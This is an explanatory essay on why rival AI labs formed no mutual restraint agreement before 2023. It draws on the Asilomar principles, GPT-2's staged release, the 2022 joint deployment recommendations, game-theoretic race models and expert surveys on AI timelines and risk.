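# Why no mutual restraint agreement among AI labs formed before 2023

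## What the labs had agreed by the end of 2022

In a mutual restraint agreement, two or more rival AI labs each commit to limit the pace of their work or the models they train or release, or to take certain minimum precautions, on condition that the others do the same. Between 2014 and the end of 2022, the leaders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic warned that a race to build advanced AI could be dangerous, fearing that labs would skimp on safety to avoid coming second. They were chiefly concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. During this period, people at these labs and their competitors endorsed shared principles, imitated some of one another's precautions and published joint advice, but no arrangement obliged any lab to slow down or to meet a common standard of care.

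### The labs and their owners

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, with AGI as their declared aim, and sold it to Google in 2014. Google already had an AI research group in California, Google Brain, and the two worked separately until Google merged them in 2023. Facebook, now Meta, opened its own AI lab in 2013.

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit co-chaired by Sam Altman and Elon Musk. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. Former OpenAI employees, including Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, founded Anthropic in 2021.

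These five were the main Western frontier labs of the period. A frontier lab is a company or institute that builds the most capable general AI models of its time. Google owned two of the five, so an agreement among all of them would have needed only four signatures, too few for the number of parties to have been the obstacle.

### Five tests for an agreement

Statements about safety were plentiful in these years, and many of them mentioned cooperation. Five tests separate a mutual restraint agreement from the rest:

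1. Two or more rivals are parties to it.
2. It sets a specific limit or precaution, so that an outsider could tell a breach from compliance.
3. Each party's duty depends on the others' keeping theirs.
4. Rivals have some way to check that a party is complying.
5. A party that breaks it loses something, such as money, access or legal standing.

The third test matters most. A lab that takes a precaution because it thinks it is right will do so without an agreement. Agreements matter for precautions that a lab would take only if its rivals did too, usually because those precautions slow its work or reduce its market share. The fourth and fifth tests concern whether an agreement would last once labs had much to lose by keeping it.

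### The Asilomar AI Principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, brought more than 100 researchers, executives and scholars to the Asilomar conference grounds in California. Scientists had met there in 1975 to set limits on biotechnology. According to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers drafted a list of principles from existing reports and surveyed the attendees before the meeting. Small groups then rewrote the list on site, sometimes producing several competing versions of one principle. A final survey measured support for each version, and each of the 23 principles adopted had the backing of at least 90% of participants.

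Principle 5 of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), titled "Race Avoidance", reads in full: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." Under Principle 4, developers should foster a culture of cooperation, trust and transparency. Principle 22 comes closest to limiting development itself. It would put AI systems that improve or copy themselves under strict safety and control measures, but it does not define "strict" or name anyone to apply the measures. Principle 18 is about avoiding an arms race in autonomous weapons, not competition between labs.

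More than 800 people signed within the month, and GeekWire named Hassabis and Musk among them. By August 2018, according to the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), the list included research leaders at DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook and OpenAI. Of the five labs, these were the ones that existed at the time. The research leaders signed as individuals, so Hassabis's signature did not bind Google.

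The signatories had no agreed safety standards for judging whether someone had cut corners, and the institute acknowledged in 2018 that the principles created no enforceable policies. People who discussed the text at the time saw the difficulty. In *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, Conn (2017) collected reactions to the fifth principle. The computing professor Susan Craw expected it to be hard to police except through people's own acceptance of it. Musk, who had signed, said companies "kind of have to race" because a competitor would otherwise crush them. Conn ended by asking how teams could review one another's safety work without giving away trade secrets.

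Some of the vagueness probably comes from the rule that every principle must satisfy nine in ten participants, which favours wording that hardly anyone has a reason to oppose. Signatories could also accept the wording while disagreeing about the facts. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the principles and endorsed the one against assuming upper limits on AI's future abilities. But he complained that it seemed to imply an immediate danger of superhuman AI, which he considered a distraction from job losses and terrorism.

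By 2017, the leading figures at the labs had read and signed a statement that rival teams should cooperate to avoid racing at the expense of safety, so ignorance of the idea cannot explain why they never agreed on specific terms.

### The staged release of GPT-2

Two years later, OpenAI tried a concrete form of restraint on its own. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and it could continue a prompt with several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI decided not to publish the full model because, according to its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), people could misuse it for misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse on social media, spam and phishing. It released a much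 smaller model, a technical paper and code for generating text, but withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights (the files needed to run it).

The authors, who included both Amodeis and Clark, called the decision an experiment and said they were not sure it was right. They conceded that other researchers could reproduce the result, but argued that a delay would limit how many organisations did so at first and give the field time to discuss what it should publish.

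In May OpenAI turned the delay into a policy it called staged release. It would publish a family of models in order of size, pausing after each to study how people used it. It released the model with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Meanwhile, research partners could examine the larger versions in private. Cornell University, for example, studied whether readers believed the model's text, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use it.

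Several other developers also limited their releases, though none had promised to. OpenAI listed them in August 2019. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, had decided against releasing a large version of its GPT-2-based system. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built a similar model, Grover, and held back its largest versions. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, had released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, which it described as equal in size to the public versions of Grover and GPT-2. This was the closest the episode came to reciprocity, because AI21 based its limit on what its competitors had already released. OpenAI's staff had also spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had yet published a full-size model. The staff concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible".

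The coordination was rudimentary. According to a footnote to the same post, it required talking candidly about proprietary systems, and OpenAI's staff were unsure whom to approach at another organisation or what procedure to follow when discussing unreleased research.

Restraint by the larger organisations also left everyone else free to publish. An undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, with no funding beyond his parents' support, announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would publish his own full-size version on 1 July 2019 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to, but he later changed his mind. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University with no earlier experience of language modelling, worked with colleagues to train a 1.5-billion-parameter copy using about 50,000 dollars' worth of cloud computing. They published it while OpenAI was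 still withholding the original. *OpenGPT-2* argued that a delay protects the public only if the model is hard to copy, which their copy had shown it was not, and that large language models were also the best available tool for detecting machine-written text. The students had tried several times to reach OpenAI's GPT-2 researchers with technical questions but failed. Google supplied the computing through a research programme, although the students said this did not imply that it endorsed their views. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) counts them among the first to sidestep OpenAI's decision.

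When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, other developers had already released larger ones. OpenAI still kept to its original schedule to give the field a complete test case. It reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. In Cornell's survey, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version already public, which suggested that releasing the full model added little risk.

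One lab had set itself a specific, publicly verifiable limit, and several others had moved the same way. The limit lasted nine months and applied only to publication. It did not slow training anywhere. That summer the chip company NVIDIA trained a model of 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of GPT-2. No developer had formally made its restraint conditional on another's, and the Brown students faced no penalty for ignoring the limit.

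GPT-3 followed in 2020, and OpenAI did not release its weights but sold access through an API, which lets customers send text to a model that stays on the provider's computers. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) treats GPT-2 and GPT-3 as two successive breaks with the field's norms on releasing models. Unlike withholding GPT-2, which earned OpenAI nothing directly, withholding GPT-3 was also its business model, so from then on outsiders could not easily tell whether a model was withheld out of caution or for profit.

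### The joint recommendations of June 2022

Selling access gave providers a new way to control use, since they could monitor customers and cut them off. It also gave providers a reason to worry about each other, because a customer one company turned away could go to a laxer one. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* describes limits on use as a collective action problem that providers can solve only by coordinating.

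The closest the labs came to a mutual restraint agreement before 2023 was *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022), a joint statement by OpenAI, AI21 Labs and Cohere dated 2 June 2022. Cohere, a start-up that sells language models to businesses, later described itself as independent, unlike OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, because it had taken no multi-billion-dollar investment from a technology giant. It made this distinction in *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), a submission to American legislators.

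The three companies gave their advice under three headings. To prohibit misuse, a provider should publish rules for using its models and enforce them with systems that might include rate limits, content filters, monitoring and approval of applications before launch. To reduce unintentional harm, it should evaluate its models thoroughly, work to lessen bias and unsafe behaviour, and document known weaknesses. Under the heading of collaboration, it should build teams with varied backgrounds, disclose what it learns about safety and misuse, and treat the workers who review model outputs with respect.

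Outsiders can check whether a company has published a usage policy, as the statement advises, but they can't easily judge whether its evaluations are thorough, because the companies set no threshold and named no tests. The companies called the practices preliminary, expected them to change significantly, and hoped other providers would adopt them. They did not make their own adherence depend on anyone else's, and they provided for no audit or penalty. The advice covered how to run a model for customers and did not limit how large a model to train or how soon to release it. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public five months after the statement, which did not require it to consult Cohere or AI21 first.

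The list of names also suggests that the statement was not a pact among frontier labs. Of the five, only OpenAI was an author. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft contributed supporting comments. Google's comment praised a thoughtful step by "these AI providers", wording that excluded Google itself. DeepMind and Meta contributed nothing. Percy Liang, who directed Stanford University's centre for research on such models, welcomed the statement as a first step and asked for more detailed principles and a process with more participants.

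### How the nearest approaches score

Five other episodes belong on the list:

- In 2015 DeepMind held a meeting of its safety board, which Musk attended in the year he helped to start OpenAI.
- The Partnership on AI, which Amazon, DeepMind, IBM, Microsoft and others launched in 2016, gave companies and non-profits a place to discuss good practice.
- After the sale of 2014, DeepMind's leaders negotiated with Google for more independent control over their technology.
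- In the assist clause of its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first.
- For much of 2022 several labs kept capable chatbots from the general public, each by its own decision.

| Approach | Two or more rivals | Specific limit | Conditional on the others | Checkable | Costly to break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
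| DeepMind's governance talks with Google, after 2014 | No | No | No | No | No |
| DeepMind safety board meeting, 2015 | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Partnership on AI, 2016 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Asilomar AI Principles, 2017 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| OpenAI's assist clause, 2018 | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Staged release of GPT-2, 2019 | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Joint recommendations, June 2022 | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No |
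| Caution over releasing chatbots, 2022 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |

Some of these scores are judgement calls. The chatbot row, for example, is marked "partly" for conditionality because each lab could see that the others were holding back, although none had said that its own caution depended on theirs. But even if the doubtful scores changed and the last two tests, which require checks and penalties, were dropped, there would still be no case in which rivals had accepted a specific limit on condition that the others accepted it too. The arrangements among several rivals were vague, and one company made the most precise commitment, the staged release, alone. Both clear passes for checkability concern the release of models, which is public, whereas training is private and no lab offered to let its rivals observe it.

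### What the explanations rest on

Why the labs never went further is partly a question of motive, and the evidence on motives is uneven. The most direct evidence is the founders' private emails, years of which became public through litigation between Musk and OpenAI. People write candidly when they don't expect publication, but lawyers chose which messages to put before the court, and the emails contain much more about OpenAI's side of the rivalry than about Google's. Journalists' books, which draw on long interviews with the people involved, fill some of that gap. But a founder who explains in 2024 or 2025 what he wanted in 2015 knows how events turned out and has a reputation to protect.

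OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (July 2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Jack Clark, warned that companies might each prefer to release only safe systems and still believe that they could not accept the delay. It added that developers cooperate when they take appropriate precautions, even if they continue to compete. It proposed better communication about risks, joint research, more openness to outside scrutiny and incentives for high standards, but included no terms for rivals to sign. The paper is good evidence that people inside a frontier lab understood the obstacle, but much weaker evidence of what their chief executive, or Microsoft, would have accepted.

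Events after 2022 can test an explanation for the lack of an agreement by showing what happened once an obstacle had shrunk. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs, including Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Alarm was widespread by then, but the signatories still thought they lacked the means to act on it. This counts against any explanation that relies on complacency alone. It is weaker evidence about 2017 or 2022, because the models, the money and the politics had all changed by 2026.

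An agreement that never formed is hard to study because it leaves few documents. Historians of a failed treaty can compare drafts and read the minutes of the session where talks broke down, but no such papers have come to light for the AI labs. If one executive raised an idea with another in private and then dropped it, there may be no record, so the lack of documents is only weak evidence that nobody tried.

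## When it makes sense for a lab to hold back

Without failed drafts to compare, we can weigh the explanations by asking how each would have changed a lab's decision. A lab that slows down alone loses ground to its rival, so whether to hold back depends partly on what it expects the rival to do. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, model this choice as a game between two companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019).

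### Four outcomes and five factors

In this game a company restrains itself if it keeps up an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, which includes testing its systems, studying their social effects and delaying a release when necessary. It races if it lets that investment fall. There are four possible outcomes, and a lab attaches a value, or payoff, to each:

- **a**: both labs restrain themselves.
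- **b**: it restrains itself while the rival races.
- **c**: it races while the rival restrains itself.
- **d**: both labs race.

Let p be the probability, by the lab's own estimate, that the rival will restrain itself. Restraint is the better choice when its average payoff is higher than that of racing:

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

The rival makes the same calculation with its own payoffs and its own estimate of the first lab. Askell and her co-authors drew five factors from the inequality, each of which makes restraint more attractive:

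1. High trust: the lab is more confident that the rival will restrain itself (p is higher).
2. Shared upside: mutual restraint is worth more to it (a is higher).
3. Low exposure: it suffers less if it holds back and the rival does not (b is higher).
4. Low advantage: it gains less by racing against a restrained rival (c is lower).
5. Shared downside: it expects a worse result if both race (d is lower).

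A rival with more to gain from mutual restraint is more likely to practise it, so increasing that gain can raise p. When a lab visibly trusts its rival more, the rival has more reason to trust it in return, and visible distrust is returned in the same way.

Askell and colleagues treated companies as if they cared only about profit, which they did not believe, in order to examine a bad case. They also assumed that the first company to build a system gains at least a moderate advantage, but acknowledged research showing that latecomers often did better in other industries. If the same were true of AI, c would be low and labs would have little reason to race.

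### How much trust restraint requires

Suppose a lab would rather share in mutual restraint than race alone (a exceeds c), but would also rather race than be the only one holding back (d exceeds b). The inequality then rearranges to

p > (d − b) / ((a − c) + (d − b))

The right-hand side is the trust threshold, the lowest probability that the rival will hold back at which holding back is also the lab's better choice. Here d − b is what a lab loses by holding back when its rival races, and a − c is what it gains by holding back instead of racing when its rival holds back. The larger the possible loss is relative to the possible gain, the more confident the lab must be that its rival will hold back.

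If a = 10, b = 0, c = 8 and d = 4, the threshold is 4 / (2 + 4), or about 0.67. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of what any lab's leaders believed. A lab that thought its rival equally likely to restrain itself or to race would expect 5 points from restraint and 6 from racing. It would therefore race, even though it values mutual restraint at 10 and mutual racing at only 4.

Most of the explanations for the missing agreement amount to a change in one of these numbers:

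| Situation | a | b | c | d | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 0.67 |
| A pact carries an expected legal cost | 9 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Racing seems nearly harmless | 10 | 0 | 8 | 7 | 0.78 |
| The lab fears this particular rival | 10 | −6 | 8 | 4 | 0.83 |
| Cheating comes to light early | 10 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 0.33 |
| The lab prefers winning to shared restraint | 10 | 0 | 11 | 4 | No level of trust suffices |

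Antitrust law lowers the lab's payoff from a pact by only one point, but that halves the margin by which the lab prefers mutual restraint to racing alone. The law could therefore deter a pact even if the lab still finds it attractive. In the third row, the lab still prefers a pact to a race, but a race now seems almost as good, so the lab has less reason to risk others breaking the pact.

The fourth row represents enmity, which is how much worse a lab thinks it would be for a particular rival to win than to win itself. The row somewhat overstates the effect, because a feared rival might also win a race that both labs had entered. If it won half of those races, d would fall by 3 points and the threshold would be 0.78. Enmity is different from distrust, which is the expectation that a rival will break its word and which lowers p. A lab may feel either one toward a rival without the other.

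Early detection raises b because the lab can start racing again before it has fallen far behind. It should also reduce what the cheater gains. If c fell from 8 to 5 as well, the threshold would be only 0.17. Early detection is the only change in the table that makes restraint easier, so it matters a great deal whether labs could check on each other.

In the last row, a lab would race even if it were certain its rival would hold back, because racing would earn it 11 points instead of 10. Better information about the rival therefore wouldn't change its choice. But if an outside body could impose a 2-point penalty for racing while the rival holds back, c would fall to 9 and the lab would hold back once p exceeded 0.80.

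### Assurance game or prisoner's dilemma

The last row of the table is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. The other rows are assurance games, in which each side prefers mutual restraint to racing alone but will hold back only if it expects the other to. An assurance game is also called a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone.

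In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, because neither lab wants to switch if it expects the other not to. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, only mutual racing is stable. To hold back, labs in an assurance game therefore need good evidence that the other will too, while labs in a prisoner's dilemma need something that changes the payoffs. Askell and colleagues noted that every adjustment that solves the prisoner's dilemma also solves the stag hunt, but the reverse is not true.

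The game the labs were playing may have depended on how dangerous their leaders thought the technology was. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, models this simply. If neither side builds a superhuman AI, both get zero. A side that builds one alone causes a catastrophe for everyone with probability q, and otherwise wins. If W is the value of winning and D is the size of the loss in a catastrophe, building alone is better than mutual restraint when (1 − q)·W exceeds q·D. The game therefore changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game when q passes W / (W + D). This happens at a 10% risk if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

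By this reasoning, low urgency and a preference for winning are partly the same obstacle, because a leader who thinks the risk is low has more reason to prefer winning. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a leader who puts the risk at 2% would prefer building alone to mutual restraint, even without being unusually ambitious.

The post concludes that an agreement is feasible in principle once the risk passes the crossover point, and that the hard part is then verification and assurance. But just past that point, the assurance needed is very high. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing to the rival −1 and a catastrophe −9, and each side wins half of the races that both enter. The trust threshold is then 0.90 at a risk of 11% and 0.44 at 20%. Fear of the rival raises the threshold. If losing is worth −3 instead of −1, the threshold at a 20% risk rises from 0.44 to 0.62. This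 fear does not affect which game the labs are in, because a lab that builds while its rival holds back cannot lose the race.

### Racing to the precipice

The analysis so far gives each lab only two options. The model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets teams choose how much safety to give up.

Each team in the model has a capability drawn at random between zero and a maximum, μ. It chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

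Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader's safety level is s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ to overtake, so winning would be worth roughly s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s·(1 − e), where e is the enmity between teams. The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, and at any higher s the second team would do better by overtaking. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or total safety if Δ is at least as large as e.

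With a lead of 0.3 and maximum enmity, the leader's safety level is 0.3, so a disaster follows 70% of the time. Halving enmity doubles the safety level to 0.6. The most capable team wins in every case, so the leader takes this risk to deter a rival that never overtakes it.

Armstrong and his co-authors also found that more information can raise the danger. With two teams, maximum enmity and μ = 2, the probability of disaster is zero if neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know both. A team that knows nothing has only a small chance of changing the result by cutting its safety a little, while a leader that knows a rival is just behind has a clear reason to cut its safety a lot.

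In the model, disaster is always least likely when the teams know nothing about capabilities, but private knowledge can be more dangerous than public knowledge. If enmity and μ are both 0.5, so that taking risks matters more than skill, the probability of disaster is 78% with private knowledge and 67% with public knowledge. Adding teams usually increases the risk. With five teams instead of two, at maximum enmity and μ = 2, the probability of disaster is at least 60% whatever the teams know. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested encouraging groups to merge, and five years later OpenAI promised something similar in its assist clause.

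The finding about information depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes that assumption by letting the weaker side win by luck. In its model, two states compete to build a dangerous military technology. Rivals that learn they are far apart compete less, while rivals that learn they are close cut their precautions sharply. Making this information public is more dangerous than keeping it private only when a small lead nearly decides the race.

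These models don't show that labs are better off unable to check each other's promises. The danger in them comes from knowing how capable a rival is, whereas an agreement requires knowing whether the rival is keeping its terms. In practice the two are hard to separate, since an inspector who checks whether a training run breaks a limit will also learn how advanced the lab is. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledged that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

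### When rivals can respond to each other

Secrecy looks worse once labs can react to what they learn. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety. If the risk is low compared with the profit from advancing, firms cannot sustain a permanent slowdown. If the risk is high, they can keep to the pace of safety research, and unconditional racing is no longer stable. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or keeping to that pace can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

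In one example from the middle range, a leader slows down for a while but its rival never does. The leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. That difference of only about 1.5% is enough for the leader to reject the slowdown.

Fudenberg and Koh then supposed that a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys a model. A firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival finds out, and the rival then responds too late to erase it. In much of the middle range, restraint lasts only if the delay before deployment is short. This reverses the lesson of the 2013 model, in which teams choose once and cannot punish a rival for speeding up.

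*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that faster detection can also make restraint harder. In its model, each firm can stop permanently but does not know whether its rival is a type that never stops. With low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, the firms may stop at once or race until disaster strikes, and with high trust two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At intermediate trust, somewhat faster detection can eliminate the outcome in which both stop at once, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Detection must be faster still before stopping first is safe enough. The benefit of early detection in the simple two-lab example therefore depends on one lab being willing to stop first.

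There is also a little experimental evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants who chose repeatedly between a safe option, which moved them one step forward, and an unsafe one, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices brought a larger immediate payoff but raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a personal setback. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers had expected less unsafe play at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. Participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option just after their opponent had, and tended to choose it more when they were behind.

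Those last two patterns come from exploratory analysis, done after the preregistered predictions failed. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, unlike a disaster that would hit every lab. The result fits the idea that people match a rival's behaviour, but it is weak evidence about how executives decide whether to sign an agreement.

### What the models leave out

Labs in the two-lab game either show restraint or race, but real labs can invest more or less in safety. Askell and colleagues acknowledged this and added that a company might underinvest without meaning to, or be unable to tell whether a rival was honouring a vague agreement. The game assumes a clear line between restraint and racing, which the Asilomar principles did not define.

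The number of labs matters too. Four owners controlled the five main Western labs, so each owner would have had to trust three others. If a single racer were enough to spoil restraint, and an owner judged each rival separately, it would need to be about 87% sure that each would hold back to reach an overall threshold of 0.67. An agreement among four owners needs few signatures, but it requires more confidence in each rival than an agreement between two. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value.

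A prisoner's dilemma can become more manageable when labs expect to face it many times. If the lab that values winning at 11 faces the same choice repeatedly against a rival that will race forever once cheated, cheating gains it 1 point once and loses it 6 points in every later round. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the lab gives each round less than a seventh of the weight of the one before. Leaders who expected the first AGI to settle the contest for good would not have expected later rounds, and Askell and colleagues warned that very rapid progress would make the labs' situation more like a single round.

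The game also assumes that the terms have already been proposed. In practice, someone first has to define the limit, persuade rivals to discuss confidential work and pay for the lawyers. If holding talks lowers each lab's payoff by 1 point and a successful pact would raise it by 6 compared with a race, talks are not worth starting when the chance of success is below one in six. Even at better odds, each lab would prefer someone else to do the organising.

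Finally, the model treats a company as a single decision-maker, although a founder who wants restraint may answer to an owner who does not. A rival therefore has to estimate whether the company will hold back, which depends on the owner as well as the founder's sincerity. If the rival is 90% sure the founder is sincere but only 70% sure the owner will agree, its confidence that the company will hold back is 63%, just below the threshold in the original example.

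## How distant the danger seemed

How a lab acts in a race depends on what its leaders believe the payoffs to be. Before 2023 most AI researchers thought human-level AI was decades away and would probably do more good than harm. Anyone who believed that had little reason to make sacrifices for a pact, and even less reason to hurry to form one.

### What distance does to the value of a pact

Labs lose money and market position from the day a mutual restraint agreement starts, but the agreement helps only if dangerous AI would otherwise arrive while it is in force. Its value therefore depends on the chance that such AI arrives in that period, the chance that its arrival ends in catastrophe, and the share of that risk that the agreement removes.

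Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving within nine years, and the median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5%. On those estimates, a nine-year pact that halved the risk would have had a 0.25% chance of preventing a catastrophe, so it would have been worth signing only if a catastrophe were at least 400 times as bad as the pact's restrictions. A leader who put the two chances at 50% and 20% would have signed if it were 20 times as bad.

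For humanity, the worst outcome is extinction, which would easily be more than 400 times as bad as what the pact gives up. A company's shareholders, however, can lose at most the whole company, so by the survey's numbers, shareholders who counted only that loss would give up no more than 0.25% of the company's value for the pact.

In the two-lab game, this belief makes racing seem nearly harmless, which raises the trust threshold.

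Delay also loses little when the danger is distant. Putting the pact off by a year would forfeit about a ninth of its benefit, and probably less, because human-level AI was least likely to arrive in the first few years. Meanwhile, the labs would learn more about what they were trying to limit. But the same argument for waiting would apply again the following year.

Even with long timelines, labs could have agreed in 2017 on limits that would apply only once AI reached a stated level of ability. These limits would have required almost no sacrifice at first, and nobody yet knew which lab would be ahead when they took effect. Low urgency therefore explains why labs rejected burdensome limits much better than it explains why they never tried a conditional agreement.

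### What AI researchers expected

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll of four groups of experts, conducted in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent put the chance of human-level AI at 50% by about 2040 to 2050, and at 90% by 2075.

A larger survey followed in May and June 2016. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had presented work at either of two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. They asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance within 45 years. Respondents also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The median was 20% for "extremely good" and 5% for "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Respondents gave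 a median chance of 10% that machines would vastly outperform people at every task within two years of reaching human level.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated nearly all the questions between June and August of that year, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, wrote to about 4,271 authors from the same two conferences and received 738 replies. The results had barely changed, with an even-chance date of 2059 and a median chance of an extremely bad outcome still at 5%.

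*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of researchers from late 2019, which used a definition of human-level AI that was slightly easier to meet. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of researchers from October 2023 and recalculates the 2022 date as 2060.

| Year of survey | Responses | Even chance of human-level AI by | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome |
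|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2019 | 524 | 2060 | 2% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |

The date by which researchers expected human-level AI moved one year earlier in the six years to 2022, then thirteen years earlier in the next fourteen months, which included the launch of ChatGPT. But researchers did not come to see human-level AI as more dangerous. The share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023.

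These figures show what people believed, but they were a poor guide to what would happen. In 2016 researchers expected AI to write a good high-school essay by about 2026, and ChatGPT was writing them by the end of 2022. Their answers also depended on the wording. When Grace and colleagues asked some respondents in 2016 when machines could do every *job*, instead of every *task*, they gave a 50% chance within 122 years instead of 45. The respondents were mostly academics (82%), not lab leaders, but they were the experts whom a sceptical owner or minister would have consulted, and many of the labs' own staff came from the same community.

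Specialists outside the labs still tend to give distant dates. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the date was 2050. These forecasts may also be too slow. The same experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would reliably complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A model from Anthropic had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

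The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Because beliefs about speed and danger are linked, a person who doubts that AGI is near will usually see less to fear from racing.

### A divided field

Respondents disagreed widely, which the medians do not show. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, while 25% gave it no chance. In the same survey, 59% thought other people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues also cite a 2022 survey of 327 language-processing researchers, in which 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out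 nuclear war, while 64% disagreed.

Lab founders and leaders were divided too. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028 in a 2011 interview and ranked AI as the century's greatest risk. Elon Musk called AI humanity's biggest existential threat in 2014. In February 2015, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

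Andrew Ng helped start Google Brain in 2011 and was running AI research at the Chinese company Baidu by 2015. That year he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He argued that the problem was too remote to work on productively, though he did not rule out that it could arise.

Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI lab from its opening in 2013, had the further objection that intelligence does not bring with it an urge to dominate. In a 2019 essay for Scientific American, "Don't Fear the Terminator", he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that this urge is a product of evolution, so a machine would lack it unless somebody built it in. Ng's view could change as AGI came closer, but evidence of rapid progress gave LeCun no reason to expect a catastrophe. He also still expected AGI to arrive late. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) lists predictions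 from interviews that year, in which Dario Amodei predicted 2026 or 2027 and LeCun predicted 2040 to 2050 or later.

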